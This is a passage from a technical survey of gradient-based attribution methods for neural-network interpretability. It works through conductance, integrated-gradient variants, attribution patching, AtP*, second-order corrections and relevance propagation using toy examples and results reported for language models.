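1. As the input moves along the line, the chain rule gives dF/dα = Σⱼ ∂G/∂hⱼ × dhⱼ/dα.
2. Integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The left side becomes F(x) − F(x′).
3. The right side becomes Σⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ × dhⱼ/dα dα, which is the sum of the conductances.

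The assumption at the start requires the units to form a complete slice of the network, meaning every route from the input to the output passes through exactly one of them. Each layer of a plain feed-forward network meets this condition. The MLP neurons in one transformer layer fail it for the same reason as the attention heads in the previous section.

Suppose a stream holds x, and a layer with a single neuron n = x² adds its output to the stream, so that F = x + n. As x goes from 0 to 2, F rises by 6. The neuron's conductance is 4, and the other 2 comes from the x term, which bypasses the neuron.

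Including the stream as an extra unit completes the slice, but its gradient has to be taken just after the neuron's output joins the stream. That gradient equals 1, so the stream scores 2 and the total with the neuron is 6. A standard backward pass to the point where the stream enters the layer instead returns 1 + 2x, since x affects the output both directly and through the neuron. Using that gradient would give the stream a score of 6 and bring the total to 10. In a real transformer, the calculation has to cover the stream at every token position, because later attention heads can read from all of them.

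### IG-inputs

IG-inputs came out of research on circuits, where the scores have to cover connections as well as components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. To score them all, researchers were using attribution patching, which multiplies the change in an edge's activation by one gradient, measured on the original prompt. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, noticed that this is essentially the gradient-times-input formula that integrated gradients had improved on for inputs. They made the same improvement and replaced the single gradient with an average:

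IG-inputsⱼ = (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x′)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The score is the unit's internal influence multiplied by its total change. Here x′ is a counterfactual prompt, and the path blends the two prompts' embeddings position by position, so the prompts must have the same number of tokens. For an edge from node u to node v, the formula uses the change in u's output and the average gradient at v's input. Since u's output is a direct input to each node it connects to, the scores of all the edges leaving u add up to u's score.

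Averaging also makes it possible to measure behaviour with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which attribution patching cannot handle. This divergence measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the ones it gave on the original prompt. It works for any task because nobody has to specify the correct answer. On the original prompt, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and attribution patching would give every edge a score of zero. The gradients are non-zero at the blended prompts along the path.

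In the two-unit example, h₁ receives 2 × 4/3 = 8/3, the same as its conductance, but h₂ receives 4 × 1 = 4, which is less than its conductance of 16/3. The total is therefore 20/3 instead of 8.

Conductance multiplies the gradient by the unit's change at every step, while IG-inputs averages the gradient first and then multiplies once by the unit's total change. The difference between an average of products and a product of averages is the covariance. Conductance therefore equals IG-inputs plus the covariance, along the path, between the gradient at the unit and the unit's rate of change. As α goes from 0 to 1, the gradient at h₂ is 2α and h₂ changes at the rate 8α, so IG-inputs leaves out a covariance of 4/3. For h₁ the covariance is zero because h₁ changes at a constant rate.

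So IG-inputs always matches conductance if a unit changes linearly along the path or its gradient stays constant. Neither is typical of a unit deep inside a network. If the two methods disagree strongly about a unit, it must change unevenly along the path, changing most where the output is unusually sensitive or insensitive to it.

IG-inputs doesn't save compute over conductance, because both need the same passes. Which scores are more useful depends on the purpose. In the previous section's example, a unit that rose and then fell back to 0 had a conductance of −1/2. IG-inputs gives it 0, because its total change is 0. Activation patching would also give 0, since the unit has the same value on both inputs and overwriting it changes nothing. IG-inputs therefore matches patching exactly in this case, but it leaves out part of the total when the goal is to divide the change in output among units.

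### IG-activations

The fourth method leaves the input alone and moves the hidden units directly. Marks and colleagues used it to score the learned features of sparse autoencoders. Writing hⱼ and hⱼ′ for the unit's values on the original and counterfactual prompts, the formula is

IG-activationsⱼ = (hⱼ − hⱼ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ (units set to h′ + α(h − h′)) dα

The result depends on whether "units" in the brackets means all the units of a layer or only one. If all the units move together, the example follows the straight line h₁ = 2α, h₂ = 4α. The average gradient is 2 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, and multiplying by the changes of 2 and 4 gives scores of 4 and 4. If only one unit moves while the other stays at its value on the original input, the gradient is always 4 for h₁ and 2 for h₂. The scores are 8 and 8, which add up to twice the change in the output.

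Moving one unit at a time is a roundabout way to do activation patching. Integrating the gradient along a single unit's path gives the difference in output between the two ends of the path, and at one end the unit has been overwritten with its counterfactual value. In the example, overwriting either unit with 0 lowers the output from 8 to 0, so each score is 8. Each score could be computed with one extra forward pass and no gradients.

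When all the units in the layer move together, their scores add up to the effect of overwriting the entire layer at once. That effect equals F(x) − F(x′) if the layer is a complete slice. The MLP neuron beside the stream is not a complete slice, and its score is 4, the drop in output from resetting the neuron and leaving the stream alone. However, the individual scores no longer predict the effects of individual patches. Each unit in the example receives 4, although overwriting it alone would lower the output by 8.

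The version in use is almost certainly the one that moves a whole layer together, although published formulas often suggest that each node moves alone. Marks and colleagues write the gradient as if a single node moved, and Arora and colleagues, who built on their code, write it the same way. But Marks and colleagues also say that the calculation can run in parallel for any number of nodes that do not depend on each other, and that the extra computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network. If each node moved alone, it would grow with the number of nodes. Hanna and colleagues describe the method as taking a fixed number of passes for each group of nodes that the model computes in parallel. Arora and colleagues count ten backward passes for their scores, which would be enough for one layer moved together but for only one neuron moved alone. A quick way to check any implementation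 is to run it on the two-unit network and see whether it returns 4 and 4 or 8 and 8.

IG-activations is slower than the methods that move the input because it has to treat each layer separately. Moving a layer changes everything downstream of it, so a later layer needs its own passes. Pythia-70M, the six-layer language model that Marks and colleagues studied, has 19 groups of nodes: the embeddings, plus the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. With ten steps for each group, IG-activations takes 190 forward and backward passes for a pair of prompts, compared with ten for IG-inputs.

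The AutoCircuit library, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders released in 2024, uses a faster variant that moves all nodes towards their counterfactual values at the same time, as Hanna and colleagues found in its code. A late node then receives inputs from earlier nodes that have already moved, so the path is no longer straight for any one layer. On GPT-2 small, this variant's circuits were less faithful than those from IG-inputs on five of six tasks. The slower version from Marks and colleagues did about as well as IG-inputs.

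The scores for the two-unit network, with exact integrals, are as follows.

| Method | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal influence | 4/3 | 1 | 7/3 | h₁ |
| Conductance | 8/3 | 16/3 | 8 | h₂ |
| IG-inputs | 8/3 | 4 | 20/3 | h₂ |
| IG-activations, layer together | 4 | 4 | 8 | Tie |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | 8 | 8 | 16 | Tie |

Internal influence and conductance rank the units in opposite orders. Two methods satisfy completeness here, but one attributes twice as much to h₂ as to h₁ and the other attributes the same amount to both, so completeness cannot determine which method to use. As the previous section explained, no theorem establishes whether to integrate along a path through the states the network actually visits or along a straight line through its activations.

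### Numerical error

Software approximates each integral with a sum over a few points, and the choice of points can matter as much as the choice of formula. The rules below all compute the conductance of the two units with five equal steps and differ only in where they measure the gradient.

| Where each step measures the gradient | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its start, nearer the baseline | 1.92 | 4.48 | 6.40 |
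| At its end, nearer the input | 3.52 | 6.08 | 9.60 |
| At its midpoint | 2.64 | 5.28 | 7.92 |
| Average of start and end (trapezoid rule) | 2.72 | 5.28 | 8.00 |
| Exact integral | 2.67 | 5.33 | 8.00 |

With five steps, the endpoint rules give totals that are off by 20%. Their error is inversely proportional to the number of steps, n. The end-of-step rule, for example, gives a total of 8 + 8/n. The midpoint rule gives 8 − 2/n², so its error is inversely proportional to the square of n, and five midpoint steps are as accurate here as 100 endpoint steps. The midpoint rule's advantage is smaller in a network built from ReLUs, where the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, because the sampled gradients don't show exactly where between two points the jump occurred.

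Sundararajan and colleagues advise comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output. This check is useful but not sufficient, because errors in individual attributions can cancel. With a single step, the trapezoid rule gives h₁ and h₂ a conductance of 4 each. The sum is exactly 8, as it should be, but one unit's true conductance is twice the other's.

For IG-inputs, the comparison is misleading because even the exact scores do not add up to the change in output. With five end-of-step gradients, IG-inputs gives 3.52 and 4.8. Their total of 8.32 is closer to the change in output than the exact total of 6.67, so someone who picked the number of steps by watching the sum would stop too early. A safer check for any of these methods is to double the number of steps and see whether the scores, or at least the ranking, stay the same.

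The published formulas use endpoint rules, but not all with the same endpoint. Hanna and colleagues include the gradient on the original prompt and leave out the one on the counterfactual. The formula in Marks and colleagues does the opposite. In the example, IG-activations with ten steps and the layer moved together gives each unit 4.4 with the original end included and 3.6 with the counterfactual end included.

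The difference becomes extreme with very few steps. Hanna and colleagues point out that their method with one step is the same as attribution patching, because the single gradient comes from the original prompt. In the example, both units would score 8. But Arora and colleagues note that the one-step version in the MIB benchmark takes its gradient on the counterfactual prompt. Both gradients in the example are 0 there, so both units would score 0. Two people could therefore report "IG-inputs with one step" but have taken their gradients on different prompts.

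A smaller problem is that some formulas omit the factor that turns a sum into an average. Marks and colleagues' printed formula adds up ten gradients without dividing by ten, and Arora and colleagues leave out the same factor when they compare the methods in an appendix. The omission does not change how units rank, but it changes which units pass a fixed threshold. Marks and colleagues selected nodes with such a threshold, typically 0.1.

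The number of steps a real model needs is less clear than the example suggests. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 for inputs, but Hanna and colleagues use five. They tried 2 to 50 steps on three tasks in GPT-2 small and measured how faithful the resulting circuits were. Two steps produced an unfaithful circuit for the task of completing a date range with a later year, but the results were much the same from three steps upwards. They suggest that finding a faithful circuit may not depend much on an accurate integral, and their scores were indeed poor estimates of the true patching effects. Their other explanation is that a counterfactual prompt is much closer to the original than a black image is to a photograph, so the gradient may vary less along the path.

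Another of their results fits the arithmetic above. They tested a baseline that averages the gradients on the original and counterfactual prompts, which is the trapezoid rule with one step. Five-step IG-inputs beat this baseline on only one of six tasks, subject–verb agreement, and two-step IG-inputs did worse than the baseline. The two-step version also uses two gradients, but it takes them from the middle of the path and the original end, so its average is weighted towards the original prompt. If a user can run only two backward passes, it is better to take the gradients at the two ends.

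Adding integration steps doesn't help when a score measures something other than what the reader wants to know. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons in a layer that were furthest from their baseline values, reset them to those values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' conductances. The mean absolute error in the first convolutional layer was 457.9 with 10 steps and 458.5 with 100. In the second, it was 255.5 and 255.7. The numerical error was already small with 10 steps, and the remaining error came from the difference between a neuron's share of the total and the effect of an intervention. Multiplying a single gradient by each neuron's change did equally well, although Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting this elsewhere because of saturation.

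Large language models may be harder to integrate over than that classifier, because a path through many layers crosses many more nonlinear functions. Arora and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Makino and colleagues, say that integrated gradients is noisy on deep models and takes a lot of compute to calculate accurately. This is one of their reasons for switching to a method that needs a single backward pass. So the few steps that were enough for circuits of heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small may not be enough for single neurons in a model with dozens of layers.

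### Names in software

The names of these methods are easy to confuse. Shrikumar and colleagues called their efficient form of conductance "Neuron Integrated Gradients", but the Captum library uses that name for a different method, which treats one neuron's activation as the output and attributes it to the network's inputs. Captum's Neuron Conductance returns each input's contribution through one neuron, like the cells of the table for the two-input network. Layer Conductance returns each neuron's total across all inputs. Layer Integrated Gradients moves a layer's activations together along a straight line, so it corresponds to IG-activations rather than conductance.

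In the table below, n is the number of steps, and one pass means a forward pass followed by a backward pass.

| Method | What moves in a straight line | What multiplies the gradient | What a layer's scores add up to | Cost | Name in Captum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal influence | The input | Nothing | No fixed total | n passes for all layers | Internal Influence |
| Conductance | The input | The unit's change at each step | F(x) − F(x′), if the layer is a complete slice | n passes for all layers, plus one forward pass | Layer Conductance |
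| IG-inputs | The input | The unit's total change | No fixed total | n passes for all layers, plus one forward pass | None |
| IG-activations, layer together | All units in the layer | The unit's total change | The effect of overwriting the whole layer | n passes for each layer, plus two forward passes | Layer Integrated Gradients |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | A single unit | The unit's total change | No fixed total; each score is that unit's patching effect | n passes for each unit, plus two forward passes | None |

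## Estimating the effect of an intervention from one gradient

The methods in the previous section build on integrated gradients. Another family builds on activation patching. Patching every component exactly can take too many forward passes, so these methods estimate the results of all the patches from one gradient. Each score estimates the effect of one patch rather than a share of the total change in output, so even perfectly accurate scores may not add up to that total.

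### A straight-line estimate of a patch

The basic method comes from Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project at Anthropic. Suppose everything that feeds into one component stays fixed and only its activation a changes. The output score m is then a function of a, and replacing a with its counterfactual value a′ has an indirect effect of m(a′) − m(a). A Taylor series expands this difference around a:

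m(a′) − m(a) = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a + ½ (a′ − a)² × ∂²m/∂a² + …

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, which is the change in activation times the gradient at the original activation. If a component's activation is a vector, as with an attention head, the method takes the dot product of the two.

The calculation takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts, to save the activations, and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, attribution patching is 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching them one at a time takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of four, because a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Kramár and colleagues trace similar formulas to work from 2016 and 2017 on speeding up and pruning image networks.

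The gradient has to come from the run that the patch would alter. Noising puts counterfactual values into the original run, so it needs the gradient on the original prompt. Nanda mostly describes denoising and therefore takes the gradient on the counterfactual prompt.

The choice of output score also affects the estimate's accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda report that most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. The score in the subject–verb example, log P("are") − log P("is"), equals the difference between the two logits, so it suits a linear estimate.

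### From components to edges

Patching an edge from node u to node v changes what v receives from u and leaves u's other connections alone. Since v reads a sum of earlier outputs, the patch shifts v's input by the change in u's output. The estimate is therefore

APᵤᵥ = (u(x′) − u(x)) × ∂m/∂(input of v)

The same backward pass gives the gradient at every node's input, so scoring the edges requires no further passes, whereas exact patching requires one forward pass per edge.

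Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used these scores to find circuits by pruning the least important edges. Averaged over their tasks, this recovered circuits better than existing methods. An earlier method, ACDC, searches for a circuit by removing edges one at a time and keeping each removal that barely changes the task score. This takes a forward pass per candidate edge, according to Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

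Researchers rarely know the right circuit in advance, but for computing shortest paths through a graph, theory predicts a minimal circuit of 10 parameters. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on this task, and edge attribution patching found the predicted circuit among 18,240 edges. Ranking the edges by their trained weights, without any gradients, also found it, so this was a fairly easy test.

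### Correct scores that do not add up

The two-unit network from the previous section shows why accurate estimates can break completeness. Its output is F = h₁h₂, where h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 4 on the original input and both are 0 on the counterfactual. F is linear in each unit when the other is fixed, so attribution patching gives the exact effect of patching either unit alone.

| Direction of the patch | Effect of patching h₁ | Effect of patching h₂ | Sum | Effect of patching both |
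|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising (counterfactual value into the original run) | −8 | −8 | −16 | −8 |
| Denoising (original value into the counterfactual run) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Because the output needs both units, each has the full indirect effect under noising and none under denoising. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes in the two units, the noising result breaks down as

change in F = 4d₁ + 2d₂ + d₁d₂ = −8 − 8 + 8 = −8

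The first two terms are the single-patch effects. The last is an interaction, which arises only when both units change. A method that satisfies completeness has to divide the interaction between the two units, so IG-activations gives each unit only half of its patching effect when it moves the whole layer together.

Nanda points out that an attention layer's attribution patching score is the sum of its heads' scores. But this sum estimates the effect of patching the heads together only if they don't interact. In the example, it predicts a change of −16, but the joint patch changes the output by −8. Scores from different layers can't simply be added either, because an early head's score already includes its influence on later heads.

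Adding up the scores therefore reveals little about the accuracy of attribution patching, although it is a useful check for conductance. To check attribution patching, researchers have to patch a sample of components.

### Where a straight line goes wrong

Real networks are nonlinear, so an estimate from one gradient can be wrong even for a single patch. Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must identify which of two people receives an object. The two methods agreed well for the outputs of individual heads and of most layers, but poorly for the first MLP layer and the residual stream, where a patch replaces much or all of the input to later layers.

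Layer normalisation explains part of the problem. Before each attention or MLP layer, the model rescales the stream to a standard length. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8). Making it slightly longer or shorter leaves the rescaled vector unchanged, so the gradient along that direction is zero. A patch that replaces (3, 4) with (−3, −4) moves along the same direction, so its estimated effect is zero even though the next layer receives the reversed vector. Patching one head usually changes a small part of the stream, in a direction unrelated to the stream's own, so the problem is mild there.

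Attention weights can also saturate. Each head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the higher that position's attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. When a single key changes, its position's weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a position's score, relative to the others, is 6 on the original prompt and −2 after the patch. Its weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025, or about −0.02. A patch in the opposite direction would use the slope at −2 and predict 0.84, close to the true change of 0.88.

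Small errors also matter when a component affects the output along several paths that nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises m by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the second path by 5%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, a twentieth of the true effect.

### Two repairs in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues focused on false negatives, meaning important components with low scores. False positives cause less trouble because a researcher can patch the highest-scoring components exactly and discard those that have little effect. An important component far down the list would never be patched. AtP* adds one fix for attention and another for cancellation.

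The attention repair recomputes the softmax exactly and uses a linear estimate only for what follows. For a query, it works as follows:

1. Save the counterfactual query, along with the original keys and attention weights.
2. Combine the counterfactual query with the original keys to get the weights that the patch would produce.
3. Multiply the change in the weights by the gradient at the weights.

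In the example above, step 3 uses the true change of −0.88 instead of −0.02. Keys require more computation because each key affects the attention of every later query, but an efficient version keeps the total for all queries and keys below two extra forward passes.

GradDrop addresses cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer while blocking the gradient through that layer. It then sums the absolute values of the scores and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the head with the two opposing paths is in layer 1 of a four-layer model, and its negative path runs through layer 2. Blocking layer 1 gives 0 because it cuts off the head. Blocking layer 2 removes the negative path and gives 10, while blocking layer 3 or 4 leaves the estimate at 0.025. The final score is 10.05 / 3 = 3.35, which is well above the true 0.5 but high enough for a researcher to notice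 the head and patch it. GradDrop takes one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, including patching components in groups, and AtP* improved on it by finding more of the components it had missed. Plain attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages, so its success did not depend on carefully matched prompts. The study compared rankings and did not measure how close the estimates came to the true effects.

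Among the neurons whose estimates GradDrop most clearly improved, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect if their direct and indirect effects cancelled. Another had no direct effect on the output, so any cancellation must have been between paths through later layers.

The best variant depends on the number of prompt pairs and the type of component. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend the attention repair alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so averaging over many pairs already reduces it. Ordinary patching may be better for whole layers, which are fewer and less linear.

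Even AtP* can miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check. They patch random groups of components and record the change in output. For each low-ranked component, they compare the average change when the group included it with the average when it did not. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among the low-ranked components. The check assumes that the effects of components in a group roughly add up, which may not hold when components depend on each other, as h₁ and h₂ do.

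### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, went back to the Taylor series and restored the next term. For a vector activation, with δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of m, the corrected estimate is

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H would be far too large to store, but the calculation only needs its product with δ. Software can compute that product by taking the gradient, multiplying it by δ, and differentiating the result. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal steps and repeat the calculation at each one. We can compare these versions by treating the attention weight from the earlier example as the output.

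| Method | Estimated change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.02 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.10 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −0.92 |
| Exact change | −0.88 |

The one-step correction barely helps because the second derivative is also tiny on the flat part of the curve. In the capped network from the first section, where the output is min(y, 1), both derivatives are exactly zero at y = 2, so the correction adds nothing. The guarantee doesn't cover such kinks because it assumes the second derivative changes smoothly along the patch.

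Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not to curvature at the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that earlier local repairs, in which they include AtP*, are structurally incomplete. That description fits the attention repair but not GradDrop, which changes the gradient through every later layer. Their main comparison omits AtP*, so it can't show which approach works better.

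The comparison covers 14 model-task pairs, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The error is the average absolute error in the scores of the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. The table shows a selection of the results, in percent.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
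| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, later year | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

One step reduced the error on 13 of the 14 pairs, by 4% to 92%. The paper's text gives a range of 72–90% for attention heads, but the table does not support it. On the remaining pair, Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that the correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

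The errors that remain after five steps are puzzling, because integrating the gradient while a single head moves should converge on the exact patching effect, as the previous section explained. Yet on Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and about 18.5% with 35, so adding steps did not help. The estimate and the patch may not have measured quite the same intervention.

A larger objection is the amount of computation the correction needs. Attribution patching shares one backward pass among all components, but the correction needs a separate second pass for each one, because a joint pass would mix in the interactions between them. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one step and ten for five steps. Exact patching takes one forward pass per head and leaves no error. Their results help show where attribution patching fails, but anyone with enough compute to correct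 the estimate for a head can usually patch that head exactly instead.

The same problem affects their reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the flagged components, which on GPT-2 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score already contains the one-step correction, so once every component has been scored, correcting only some of them saves no computation. The score could still help decide which components to give a more compute-intensive calculation.

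In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 ranks 7th by true effect on the indirect-object task. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

### One name, several formulas

Papers do not always define edge attribution patching the same way. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) defines it in an appendix as the edge's activation times the gradient, without subtracting the counterfactual activation. The paper's experiments use IG-inputs, for which it gives the correct difference, so the error does not affect its results, but anyone who implemented the appendix formula would get a different method.

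Leaving out the counterfactual activation is equivalent to setting it to zero. The change in activation becomes 0 − a, so apart from the sign, the formula estimates the effect of deleting the edge's contribution. Suppose an edge carries 5.0 on "The teacher" and 5.1 on "The teachers", and the gradient is 2. The score should be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, because the edge hardly responds to whether the noun is singular or plural. Using the raw activation instead gives 5 × 2 = 10. An edge that only signals that a noun is present could therefore top a ranking meant to show how the model distinguishes singular from plural.

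Correct versions also differ in ways that affect their output. Seth and colleagues subtract the counterfactual activation from the original one, while He and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which reverses every sign. This doesn't change a ranking by absolute value, but it does change a circuit that keeps only positive scores. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging, while He and colleagues take it after averaging. An edge that scores +2 on one pair and −2 on another gets a final score of 2 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

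Running an implementation with the same prompt as both the original and the counterfactual reveals whether the subtraction is missing. The patch then changes nothing, so every score should be zero, but activation times gradient will generally return non-zero scores.

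## Changing the backward pass

AtP* and the second-order correction use extra computation to improve on attribution patching. Another group of methods keeps the forward pass unchanged but changes how gradients flow back through operations such as normalisation and softmax. These methods still score every component with one backward pass, but the modified gradient is no longer the derivative of the model's output.

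### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to score the pixels in an image classifier's input. LRP starts with the output score, called relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer below. Each unit's share is then divided among its own inputs, and this repeats down to the pixels. Under the conservation rule, the relevance in every layer must add up to the output F(x).

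In a linear layer, each input to a unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, which is its value times its weight. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −1, so the unit's activation is 5. If the unit's relevance is 10, the inputs receive 12 and −2. When contributions nearly cancel, the shares become very large. Contributions of 6 and −5.9, for example, give the inputs 60 and −59 times the unit's relevance. To limit this, the common ε-rule adds a small number to the sum of the contributions before dividing by it, so relevance is only approximately conserved.

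Software can compute LRP as the input times a modified gradient, the form that *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses. Linear layers keep their ordinary gradient, and other operations get a substitute. For activation functions, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes an identity rule, which passes a unit's relevance through unchanged. Llama models use the activation function SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ(x) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Treating σ(x) as a constant in the backward pass has the same effect as the identity rule.

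SiLU, x·σ(x), reaches its lowest value, −0.28, near x = −1.28. The curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient times the input is 0. If the backward pass treats σ(x) as a constant, the gradient becomes σ(−1.28) = 0.22, and multiplying it by the input gives −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is the unit's output. This modified gradient is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point on the curve, rather than the slope of the curve at that point.

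LRP scores hidden units as it propagates relevance back to the input, so it did not need a separate extension to cover them. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the propagation at a chosen layer of a translation model to score its attention heads. The documentation of LXT, a library for LRP in transformers, describes the relevance of every neuron as a by-product of the propagation.

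### Two ways through attention

An attention head multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the input. CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues, 2022) treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values. It carries the weights' half back through the softmax with a first-order approximation, then divides the result equally between queries and keys. *AttnLRP* reports that the method takes about as much computation as a single backward pass.

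*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal splitting makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. One example is y = x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, which gives y = 24.

| Order of calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Drop in y when the input becomes 0, in either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

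They also trained an attention network without a softmax and computed its output by multiplying the matrices in two different orders. The outputs were the same, but the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

Another problem is that the softmax step in AttnLRP does not always conserve relevance, although You and colleagues describe the rules as conserving it locally. Suppose two positions have equal attention scores of 1, and their weights receive relevances of 5 and 1. The rule they give for this step passes back 2 and −2, so the total falls from 6 to 0.

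You et al. compared the scores of BERT's input words with the effect of masking each word. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00 respectively. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers. These results concern input words in one fairly small model, but they suggest that ignoring the softmax can be better than approximating it badly.

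### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined LRP with attribution patching. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with LRP's modified one:

RelP = (a′ − a) · ∂m̃/∂a

Here m̃ is the output score of a substitute model that gives the same output as the original on the current prompt but has simpler derivatives. Arora and colleagues developed the method at the same time and applied it to single neurons. For a Llama model, the substitute makes four changes:

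| Operation | Calculation | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The stream divided by a measure of its size | Hold the size constant |
| Attention | A weighted sum of values | Hold the weights constant |
| SiLU | x × σ(x) | Hold σ(x) constant |
| Gated MLP | The product of two projections of the stream | Halve the gradient |

RelP takes the same number of passes as attribution patching, but users have to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

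In the previous section's example, patching (−3, −4) into a stream of (3, 4) reversed the rescaled vector, but the ordinary gradient predicted no change. A modified gradient that holds the stream's length at 5 predicts the exact change, (−1.2, −1.6). If the patch is (6, 8), the rescaled vector stays the same, so the ordinary gradient is correct and the modified one wrongly predicts a change of (0.6, 0.8).

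Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs from the indirect-object task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, so this result supports the other rules but does not test the halving rule.

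### The half rule

A gated MLP computes two linear projections of its input, passes one through SiLU and multiplies the results. If the two factors are g = 3 and u = 2, their product h is 6. The gradient of h is 2 with respect to g and 3 with respect to u, so input times gradient gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the output. Halving both gradients brings the total back to 6.

Arora and colleagues prove that the factor is always 2. If σ is held constant and there are no bias terms (constants added to a layer's output), g and u are both linear in the layer's input x.

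1. The product rule gives ∂h/∂x = u × ∂g/∂x + g × ∂u/∂x.
2. Multiply by x and add over its coordinates. Because g and u are linear, x · ∂g/∂x = g and x · ∂u/∂x = u.
3. The total is ug + gu = 2h, so half the gradient gives h.

Without the half rule, every gated MLP on a path would double the path's score. A path through five of them would count 32 times as much as it should, relative to one that stays in the residual stream. Early components would then tend to rank too high, because their effects can pass through more layers.

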